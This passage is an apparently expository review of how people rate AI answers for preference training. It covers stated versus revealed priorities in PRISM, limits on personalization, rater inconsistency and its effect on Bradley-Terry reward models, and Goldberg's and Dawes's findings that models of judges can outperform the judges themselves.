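Chen and colleagues think the text proxies may have been at fault, because most of them barely correlated with the perceptions they were meant to represent. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the true g is 0.85 for an attribute as people perceive it, and the proxy correlates at 0.1 with that perception. The expected g for the proxy is then about 0.085, which is less than its standard error of 0.09. With a proxy this weak, even raters who followed their stated priorities would usually appear not to follow them.

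The profiles may have an unfair advantage over the lens composites, however. Each profile averages many people's perceptions, which removes much of the random error, whereas the composites correlated at only 0.01 to 0.12 with perceptions in the held-out half of the sample. The profiles might also measure general quality. Across the 21 models, the seven profiles correlated at 0.92 on average, so people nearly always considered a model helpful and fluent if they considered it factual.

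Two checks suggest that general quality does not fully explain the result. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average g fell from 0.93 (its value when they tested the profiles without the other two measures) to -0.06. When they removed the quality the seven profiles shared, g was still 0.29. People who cared about safety therefore gave relatively higher ratings to models that others perceived as safe, not just to models that others liked.

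Weights also varied with the request, so no single list of priorities can describe them. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher, and the penalty for refusal language 1.18 points smaller, in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations on topics the participant chose. Longer prompts also raised the weight on length.

The design can't separate all of these explanations. Participants rated perceived attributes only for the answers they had chosen, so the profiles leave out how a model's rejected answers seemed. Nobody independently checked whether the answers were factually correct or whether their warnings were appropriate. The profiles also describe whole models, so they don't show what in an answer made it seem safe or factual. They are both closer to how people think about the attributes and more reliable than the other measures, and the effects of these two differences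 can't be separated. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that varies attributes and concrete features independently, and asks people about both at the same level of detail.

### Requests about length, and reasons for choices

Participants were more informative about length when they raised it themselves. They could write feedback at the end of each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. They found at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and for shorter answers from 7%.

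People gave length less weight if they asked for shorter answers in their other conversations, and more if they asked for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation difference in these requests was associated with a difference of 0.78 rating points in the weight. The slope implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a weight 6.16 points lower than someone who made no requests, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, because few participants made such requests often. The association held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities on the seven sliders did not detectably improve predictions of how much weight they gave length.

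A developer might therefore learn more about this weight by asking people about length than by asking about helpfulness or factuality. But the requests were reactions to particular answers, so they do not prove that people could have stated the preference before seeing an answer. The rules also missed about four in five requests that a human coder found, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples. About a quarter of their flags were false positives. Requests had no detectable link to the weight on length in the same conversation.

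Participants' reasons for choosing an answer were less useful for identifying cues. People who gave factuality as their reason usually also rated the answer as factual (standardized association 0.55), but giving that reason was barely associated with the text proxy (0.03) or with length (0.05). As Nisbett and Wilson might have predicted, someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be sincerely describing an impression without identifying what produced it. Participants also gave their reasons and ratings together, after making the choice, so the 0.55 association may partly reflect a wish to be consistent.

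Movva and colleagues found more informative explanations in Community Alignment. An AI model compared 5,000 written explanations with the features that most distinguished the two answers, and 60.4% matched at least one feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that did not distinguish the answers. Raters were evidently describing real differences between the answers. This is weaker evidence that the explanations were correct, because a real difference may not have influenced the rater's choice.

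### Individual weights and personal predictions

If people differ in how much they reward length, an assistant might serve them better by learning each person's preference. In PRISM, the weight people put on length averaged 0.23, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 between people, in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal. The evidence for such stable differences comes mainly from one family of statistical models. A method with fewer assumptions gave estimates too imprecise to confirm stable differences for length.

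Identifying those 9% is much harder. Chen and colleagues randomly divided each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the person's weights separately in each half. The correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.021 across the twelve features. The differences between people could still be real. When the researchers simulated people with stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was only 0.044, because a median of six conversations per person is too few to measure those differences.

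The simulation also gives a rough estimate of how many conversations would be enough. If halves of about three conversations correlate at 0.044, the standard formula for lengthening a test (Spearman–Brown) implies that a person would have to rate about 65 conversations for their estimated weight on length to reach a reliability of 0.5, and about 260 to reach 0.8. Most users probably wouldn't rate that many.

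Accordingly, personal information did little to help predict choices. A pooled model, which used the same weights for everyone, ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. The table shows how this accuracy changed when Chen and colleagues added information about each person or improved the pooled model instead.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
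| Add the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, using aggregate profiles | +0.02 |
| Add the person's own estimated feature weights | -0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, using the text features | -0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | -0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is 13 more correct predictions in every 10,000 pairs, compared with 111 more from the better pooled model. Written feedback was the only personal information added to the model that produced a gain with a 95% interval above zero, and the researchers did not correct for having tried twelve kinds of information. Weights estimated for each person improved predictions of the size of ratings, but not of which answer a person would rate higher.

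Personalization may be more worthwhile for a feature that divides people strongly. In Community Alignment, where raters differed most over whether answers used paragraphs or lists, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning only a person's weight on this feature, from 16 of their conversations, improved the AUC by up to 1.1%. Choosing conversations where the answers differed most in format sped up the learning, in line with McClelland's advice on informative cases.

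### Tastes in creative writing

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison to the PRISM study, with fewer people but many more judgments from each. Its 60 readers first described their reading habits and rated the importance of twelve qualities, such as a gripping plot or an original style. Each then chose between 150-word passages in 100 pairs. Most passages came from novels, poems and online stories, and some pairs included one by a language model.

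Three people read each set of pairs, and they agreed only slightly, with an average kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.14. If the two options in a pair are equally popular, that means agreeing about 57% of the time, compared with 73% for the InstructGPT contractors. The readers differed nearly as much in which qualities they said mattered to them.

A model trained on a single reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, whereas the best model of the majority's choices reached 67.7%. Unlike the PRISM results, this suggests a large benefit from personal data, but the benefit is doubtful because Chung and colleagues trained each model for ten rounds and reported the round with the best accuracy on the test pairs. Each personal test set had only ten pairs. If they picked the best round separately for each test set, and the rounds were independent,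 a model that guessed at random would score about 74%. Successive rounds are not independent, so the true inflation is smaller. The majority's test sets had about 200 pairs each, so chance could raise those scores much less.

Language models given only instructions, sometimes with a few examples, did not have this problem because they had no training rounds to choose from. All of them predicted the majority's choices better than any of them predicted an individual's. They may just be better at guessing general taste, but this is another reason not to conclude from the 75.8% that personal taste is easier to predict.

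Stated preferences also helped little in LiteraryTaste. Chung and colleagues found that they contained some relevant information, but models that used them did not necessarily predict better than a model of one reader's choices alone. Poor measurement may again be part of the reason, because the survey asked about broad qualities, as PRISM's did. For example, a reader who values "skillful and rich language" could prefer either long or short sentences.

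Some of what people like in writing may also be hard for anyone to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models trained directly on texts and human verdicts with models that used only written criteria and programmed checks. The verdicts were real-world outcomes such as prizes, votes and acceptances, not ratings of AI answers. Written criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in creative writing, humour and peer review. Since AI systems had searched extensively for these criteria, a reader's answers to a short survey would probably capture less.

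## How inconsistent judges are, and what inconsistency does to the data

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same two texts again, so no model can predict all of a rater's choices. Researchers often call whatever their model fails to predict "noise", but inconsistency is only one of four things the word covers.

Suppose a model predicts that a rater will give an answer 60 points, and the rater gives it 80. The rater may have been in a good mood and would give it 65 tomorrow. Or the model may have pooled many raters, and this one always likes jokes more than the others do. The rater may use the listed cues in a nonlinear way, for instance by rewarding detail only in well-organized answers. Finally, the rater may be responding to a cue the analyst left out. A researcher can partly tell these causes apart by what they affect:

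| Cause | Lowers test-retest reliability? | Lowers R_s in a model of one judge? | Lowers agreement between judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of mind about the same case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable differences between judges | No | No | Yes |
| Nonlinear use of cues | No | Yes | Only if judges differ in it |
| Use of omitted cues | No | Yes | Only if judges differ in it |

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) also distinguishes two reasons a person's answers may change. Their preferences may shift after a number of decisions, or their preferences may stay the same while their responses contain random error.

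### Why R_s is not reliability

Test-retest reliability is usually the correlation between the judgments a judge makes of the same cases on two occasions, whereas R_s measures how well a weighted sum of the cues fits the judgments from one occasion.

Suppose two raters each have an R_s of 0.70, so the cues explain 49% of the variance in each one's scores. One rater gives the same scores a week later, so the unexplained 51% must come from omitted cues or nonlinear rules, which a better model could capture. The other rater's two sets of scores correlate at only 0.49. The weighted sum already explains all the repeatable variance in this rater's scores, so adding cues would not help.

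To find the limit for any model, write each judgment as Y = T + E. T is the judge's average response to the case, and E is the deviation on that occasion. If the deviations are unrelated to T and to one another, the two sets of judgments have only T in common, and their correlation is

reliability = var(T)/var(Y)

A fixed model always gives the same case the same score, so the best it can do is reproduce T. This limits its correlation with single judgments to sd(T)/sd(Y), which is the square root of the reliability. For the rater with a reliability of 0.49, the cap is 0.70. The same cap applies to a large reward model and a weighted sum. If judges remember their earlier responses, their deviations from T will be similar on both occasions, and the calculated cap will be too high.

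### Noise or policy

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments and divide it into three types. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives an example of each. *Level noise* is variation in people's average judgments, as when some judges give harsher sentences for bank robbery than others. *Pattern noise* is variation in how individuals respond to specific cases, as when insurance underwriters price the same policy differently. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating is related to actual performance and the rest is noise.

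Three lens-model researchers, Michael Doherty, Thomas Stewart and James Holzworth, replied in the newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2021). They pointed out that their field had studied inconsistency and disagreement since 1955, and they objected to the term "stable pattern noise" for the part of pattern noise that a judge repeats from one occasion to the next. Lens-model researchers call this part the judge's policy. It reflects the judge's goals, values and training, and differences in policy may be honest differences of opinion. The objection is especially strong for ratings of AI answers, because two people can reasonably prefer different condolence letters, whereas two underwriters who quote different premiums for the same risk can't both be right.

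The reply estimates occasion noise as 1 - R_s^2. This is accurate only if the repeatable part of the judge's ratings is a weighted sum of the listed cues. One of its examples is a 1976 study in which 16 insurance managers judged 200 job candidates, each described by 66 cues. Their R_s on new cases ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, which Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth describe as low to moderate consistency. But the managers may have been more consistent, because with 66 cues and only 200 cases, errors in the estimated weights lower R_s on new cases. If the regression used every cue, a manager with a true R_s of 0.80 would get about 0.71.

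### Retests of professionals and students

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies that retested professional judges on realistic cases in medicine and psychology, meteorology, personnel management and business. Some studies repeated a few cases within one session, while others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between the two designs and between fields. Ashton concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager".

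Few policy-capturing studies report test-retest reliability. Zhu and colleagues averaged the estimates from those that do and got 0.78. At that reliability, a model's correlation with single judgments can be at most about 0.88, the square root of 0.78. Karelaia and Hogarth's average R_s was 0.80. If both averages described the same judge, a linear model of the cues would explain 64% of the variance in judgments. Another 14% would be repeatable but missing from the linear model, and 22% would not be repeatable.

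The average reliability of 0.78 may be too high for raters of AI answers. Reliability was higher on paper than online, and when people said what they would do rather than reported attitudes or perceptions. Researchers who found low reliability may also have been less likely to report it. Fourteen other factors that Zhu and colleagues examined made no clear difference.

Judges can be inconsistent even when their policy for weighing cues is stable. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983), 33 students rated 50 hypothetical public utility plants and repeated the task two weeks later. Regression models of their judgments gave more stable predictions than the judgments did, though individuals varied widely. Most students therefore seem to have kept roughly the same weights and departed from them differently each time. A model can become more accurate than its judge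 by removing these departures.

### Retests of people who judge AI output

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model had access to personal facts about the participant when it wrote one answer but not the other. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight.

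With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if the ten people differed in consistency. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so chance agreement was below 50%. Random second judgments that included ties as often as the main data did (18%) would have matched only about 41% of the time.

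*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) used a much longer delay but only one rater. A representative of a disability organization scored images from 1 to 5 for how well they portrayed the community, then rescored some of them six months later. The weighted kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and larger changes lower it more. Most scores that changed moved by one point. After looking at the images, the researchers attributed the changes to shifts in the rater's sensitivity to errors, not to ambiguous images.

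Repeated ratings were much more stable in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5. Each saw three pairs again later in the session, in reverse order and after at least 12 other items. All 24 repeats were within one point of the original rating. For overall similarity, 16 were identical, compared with 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning.

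The choice of scale explains much of the apparent contrast. Sixteen out of 24 is 67%, almost the same as the 68% for preferences. A slight change of view moves a rating on a five-point scale by one point, which looks like stability, but it reverses a choice between two nearly equal answers.

The delays and tasks also differed. Annotators may remember a rating from earlier in the session, but probably not one from six months ago. They can judge how similar two texts are from the texts alone, but how much personal detail they want in an answer may depend on their mood. No study varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

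The annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another. On overall similarity, two annotators' scores were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons, while each annotator's own repeat scores were always within one point. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from lasting differences between annotators. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people twice scored how much each section of 50 research papers contributed, and their rankings also changed very little. An AI annotator was even more consistent, but the paper warns that this doesn't make it more accurate.

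### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may not express a preference at all, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds:

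- *Non-attitudes*, where the rater has no view but has to enter something.
- *Constructed preferences*, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out.
- *Measurement artifacts*, such as a rating by someone who misread the answer.
- *Genuine preferences*, which may still be more or less firm.

An analysis of PRISM found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The analysis classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye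 West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the breakdown doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The categories also depend partly on content, since an unstable rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude, while one of a controversial answer usually counts as a constructed preference. PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side, so someone might sensibly give the same greeting a high score next to three poor answers and a low score next to three better ones.

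The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But the second request was for a plan to maximize power output, so the person may have read it as an engineering question.

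Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the limits of the scale, because someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 points that the paper's abstract attributes to filtering.

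Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a more flexible statistical model of noise would not be enough, because the four kinds of rating need different remedies. A developer might discard non-attitudes, for example, but reword a question that produces artifacts. They also argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistency, since it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model. Such filtering could also change whose values the data represent, since in PluriHarms it would remove more of the permissive raters.

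Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret the question. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass a retest.

### Changed views or random choices

A rater who changes a choice may have reconsidered, and a developer would usually want to keep the new view. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such changes from random ones. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session.

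On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the features favored different options. A smaller earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found changes in about 10% to 18% of responses to controversial moral scenarios. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time at random, two of their responses to the same question agree 68% of the time. The least stable kidney choices were therefore about as unstable as the comparisons of AI answers.

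The order of a judge's choices can help distinguish a changed view from noise. A judge who chooses A, A, B, B over four sessions has probably changed their mind, while one who chooses A, B, A, B probably has no firm view. Both depart from their usual choice at the same rate, so the rate alone can't tell these cases apart.

Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and measured how often two sessions' models made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of -0.12). Random slips alone would not produce this decline, so it is some evidence that people's views changed. However, each model was fitted to only 60 choices, so two models of someone with fixed weights would still differ by chance, especially if they made many slips. This may be one reason people with unstable responses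 also tended to have unstable models.

The researchers divided people at the median on both measures. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave them. Relying on fewer features could mean that people had worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should use their later choices. It could also mean they were tired, in which case the earlier choices would be better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

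Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. Changed views could explain this gap, but so could random slips, which are also impossible to predict. Better evidence that views changed is that the unstable group's errors increased with the number of choices since training in three of four tests. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, so the results may not apply to doctors. They also may not apply to less committed raters, since about two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions.

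### What random flips do to training data

Retests can be used to estimate how many labels in a preference dataset are wrong, in the sense that they are the opposite of what the rater usually prefers. Suppose each rater has a settled preference between two answers, but each judgment independently comes out reversed with probability e. Two judgments of the same pair agree if neither is reversed or if both are:

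agreement = (1 - e)^2 + e^2

The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that e is 0.20, since 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. Given the small sample, e could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.31. The 0.20 may also be an overestimate, because some disagreements were switches to a tie rather than reversals. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of choices are random, which implies an e of only 0.05, because half the random choices match the true preference by chance. Raters would then agree with themselves about 90% of the time.

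The formula would give the same result if raters had no settled preference and picked one answer 80% of the time, so repeating a single pair can't show whether they have a settled preference. But if people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, they should be more consistent when they like one answer much more than the other. The higher agreement for strong preferences fits this prediction, although the evidence is weak.

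Flips also reduce agreement between raters. Raters with identical preferences and a flip rate (e) of 0.16 would agree 73% of the time, as the InstructGPT contractors did.

Now let p be the probability that a rater would choose answer A if there were no flips. The rater will record a choice of A either by preferring A and not flipping, or by preferring B and flipping:

P(A recorded) = (1 - e)p + e(1 - p) = e + (1 - 2e)p

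With e = 0.20, this is 0.20 + 0.60p, so the recorded probability always lies between 0.20 and 0.80. A reward model that fits these probabilities with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula will underestimate the differences between answers:

| True reward difference | Chance of choosing A without flips | Chance with e = 0.20 | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
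| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.22 |

The better answer still gets the higher score, so these flips don't change the ranking of answers. But large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones, and no fitted difference can exceed 1.39. The fitted scores are also slightly inconsistent. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the two fitted differences add up to 1.14 (twice 0.57), but direct comparisons of A and C give 0.99. A developer can avoid these distortions by including e in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, but needs repeated judgments to estimate e. With 500 repeats instead of 75, the interval for e would narrow to roughly 0.17 to 0.23.

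Flips also make cue weights harder to detect. For small weights, an e of 0.20 reduces the fitted weight to 60% of its true value, so the developer needs 1/0.6^2, or about 2.8, times as many comparisons for the same statistical power. Detecting a weight of 0.3 then takes 500 comparisons instead of 180. Even a perfect model of the raters' settled preferences would predict only 80% of their recorded choices.

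### When inconsistency depends on the cues

The calculation assumes that all comparisons have the same flip rate, but real raters probably make more mistakes on some cues than on others. They can see at a glance which answer is longer, but checking a fact takes effort. Suppose raters truly give accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, but flip 30% of the time when two answers differ only in accuracy and 5% when they differ only in length.

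| Cue that differs | True weight | Flip rate | Chance of choosing the answer with more of the cue | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Length | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The fitted model gives length more weight than accuracy, although the raters care twice as much about accuracy as about length. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this.

Slips can also favour one side. A rater who doesn't care about length might get tired and pick the longer answer without reading in 20% of comparisons. If the two answers are otherwise equally good, this rater will choose the longer one 60% of the time (half of the 80% they read, plus all of the 20% they don't). The fitted weight on length is then 0.41, although the true weight is zero. A rater who always picked the longer answer would create an even larger weight and would make the same choices on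 every retest.

Averaging over several raters reduces their independent errors but not the ones they share. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people rated responses to 100 PRISM prompts, either as text or as audio. For text, a single person's ratings had a reliability (agreement with other raters) of 0.24, while the average of about nine people's ratings reached 0.74. But people also tended to give higher ratings to longer responses and to whichever response they saw second. Randomizing the order, as Broukhim and colleagues did, cancels the order effect on average. It doesn't cancel the length effect, because each response has the same length for every rater.

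## Why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge

When a rater departs at random from their usual weights, their judgment tends to become less accurate. A statistical model of the rater applies the same weights to every answer, so it avoids these slips. But it also leaves out anything useful the rater noticed that the weights don't cover. The model will be more accurate than the rater if avoiding the slips improves accuracy more than losing this extra knowledge reduces it.

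### Goldberg's condition

Goldberg derived the exact condition from the lens model equation. The model's score for a case is P_s, the weighted sum of cues fitted to the judge's judgments. To find the accuracy of these scores, put them into the equation in place of the judgments. A weighted sum of the cues predicts itself perfectly, so R_s becomes 1. It also has no residual, so the term with C disappears. The model's accuracy is therefore

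r_m = G R_e

Subtracting the judge's achievement gives the model's advantage:

r_m - r_a = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C sqrt(1 - R_e^2) sqrt(1 - R_s^2)

The first term is the gain from applying the weights every time, and the second is the loss from discarding valid knowledge in the judge's residual.

The rater in the earlier worked example has G = 0.80, R_e = 0.70, R_s = 0.75 and C = 0.10. The rater's achievement is 0.47 and the model's is 0.56. Replacing the rater with the model adds 0.14 through consistency and subtracts about 0.05 through lost knowledge. The rater would be more accurate than the model only if C exceeded about 0.30, six times the average of 0.05 that Karelaia and Hogarth found.

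A more consistent rater needs less of this extra knowledge to match the model. The table changes R_s and keeps the other values.

| Response consistency, R_s | Model's advantage when C = 0.10 | C at which rater and model are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

A low R_s can also come from a consistent habit, such as favouring answers that agree with the rater's politics. If politics is not among the cues and is unrelated to them, a model of this rater will leave out the habit along with the random errors. The model's advantage over the rater may therefore not come entirely from removing inconsistency.

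### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested the idea on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists with varied training and experience rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

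Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores. If they were right, a plain weighted sum of the scores should have done badly. Goldberg fitted one to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the accuracy of these models with that of the clinicians.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
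|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the scores | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | 0.16 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

The model was more accurate than its clinician in 25 of the 29 cases (86%). In the other four, the clinician was ahead by no more than about 0.01. C averaged 0.08, so the clinicians had some valid knowledge that the models missed. But given the clinicians' other lens-model values, C would have had to reach about 0.13 to make up for their inconsistency.

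These models had an advantage because Goldberg tested them on the same patients whose ratings by the clinicians he had used to estimate the weights. So he also fitted the models to part of the sample and compared them with the clinicians on the remaining patients.

| Patients used to fit each model | Models more accurate than their clinician | Average advantage of the model |
|---|---|---|
| All 861 (no new patients) | 86% | 0.03 |
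| 430 | 86% | 0.03 |
| 215 | 79% | 0.02 |
| 123 | 79% | 0.02 |
| 86 | 72% | 0.02 |

Models fitted to a tenth of the cases kept most of their advantage over the judges, but the advantage nearly disappeared with very few cases. At the clinic where the clinicians were most accurate, models fitted to 33 patients outperformed them 62% of the time, by an average of 0.01. PRISM participants gave about 21 ratings each, so a regression on a dozen features, fitted separately to each participant, would probably be less accurate than the participant.

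The improvement is reliable but small. With an increase in correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, the typical model explained about 10% of the variance in diagnoses, compared with 8% for the typical clinician. The result also varied from place to place. In a sample of 181 patients, the typical model did worse than the typical clinician, with a correlation of 0.13 compared with 0.20.

### Averaging the judges instead

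Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings into what he called the composite judge, which correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis. This was 0.07 higher than the typical clinician's correlation, more than twice the gain from modeling individual clinicians. A model of the composite judge did slightly worse than the composite itself, at 0.33.

The terms of the equation explain why modeling helped one clinician and not the average of all of them:

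| | Typical clinician | Composite judge |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Response consistency, R_s | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Residual agreement, C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C at which judge and model are equally accurate | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Averaging cancels most of the random errors that different clinicians make, so the composite judge was already consistent and a model had little random error left to remove. Averaging did not cancel valid knowledge that several clinicians shared, so that knowledge made up a larger part of the residual. A model discards this knowledge, which reduced accuracy more than the extra consistency increased it. The difference of 0.02 is small, though, and the model was more accurate than the composite in three of the seven samples.

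Other studies have had mixed results on whether a model can be more accurate than the average of several judges. Armstrong (2001) describes three of them in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review for forecasters. When 98 psychology students predicted the grades of new graduate students, most of the models based on one psychology student's predictions were more accurate than the combined forecast of all 98. At the University of Oregon, a model of an admissions committee was more accurate than the committee's average rating, which usually came from about five people. But when 16 sales managers predicted which insurance agents would succeed, a model of their consensus was no better than the consensus itself.

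The number of judges is probably part of the explanation. Suppose several raters share one policy, with the G, R_e and R_s of the earlier example, and their residuals are only independent noise. One rater then has an accuracy of 0.42, the average of three raters 0.50, the average of five 0.52 and the average of ten 0.54. A perfect model of their policy has an accuracy of 0.56. So modeling can still improve on a panel of three, but hardly at all on a panel of 29.

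Averaging also takes more of the judges' time, because every judge has to see every case. A model needs their judgments only once and can then score any number of new cases. Goldberg suggested modeling the composite when experts' time is scarce, even though the model is slightly less accurate than the composite itself. A model fitted to pooled ratings averages the raters' policies even when no two of them rated the same answer.

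Modeling only the best judge would take even less work, and the most accurate model of a single clinician, at 0.43, was well ahead of the composite. But Goldberg found no way to identify this clinician without knowing the diagnoses. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the composite were about as accurate as the composite, while models of those who disagreed with it were either much more or much less accurate.

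### Captured expertise or consistency alone?

Goldberg and others thought that a model of a judge succeeds because it separates the judge's sound policy from the inconsistency in how the judge applies it. If this is the full explanation, the model's accuracy should depend on using the judge's weights. Researchers tested this by replacing those weights with arbitrary ones and applying them just as consistently.

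Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports such a test on the Oregon admissions committee. The committee's ratings of students correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. Dawes then standardized three cues (an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings, compared with 0.38 for a regression fitted to the faculty ratings of half the students and tested on the others.

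A model of the committee improved on the committee by much less. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, put the gain at 0.06, which would bring the model's accuracy to about 0.25. By that comparison, the committee's weights were considerably worse than weights chosen without any view of which cues matter more.

The committee's 0.19 is a rough figure, since only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings. It may also be too low, because the committee had rejected the applicants it rated poorly, and a narrow range of ratings weakens a correlation. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but equal weights have done well elsewhere too. Armstrong reports that when Dawes and Corrigan in 1974 reanalysed four earlier studies, including Goldberg's, equal weights were more accurate than the models of the judges.

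Dawes and Corrigan also drew a set of weights at random, gave each one the correct sign, and applied the set to every case. On average, these random weights were more accurate than the human judges. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, a talk on the same research, Dawes adds that they also beat models of the judges. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, conclude that the idea of a model capturing a judge's reliable strategy "came crashing down" with this finding.

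#### Random weights in hiring

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated consistency from good weighting more carefully. Their three samples covered 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. The criterion was the supervisor's later rating of the candidate's performance.

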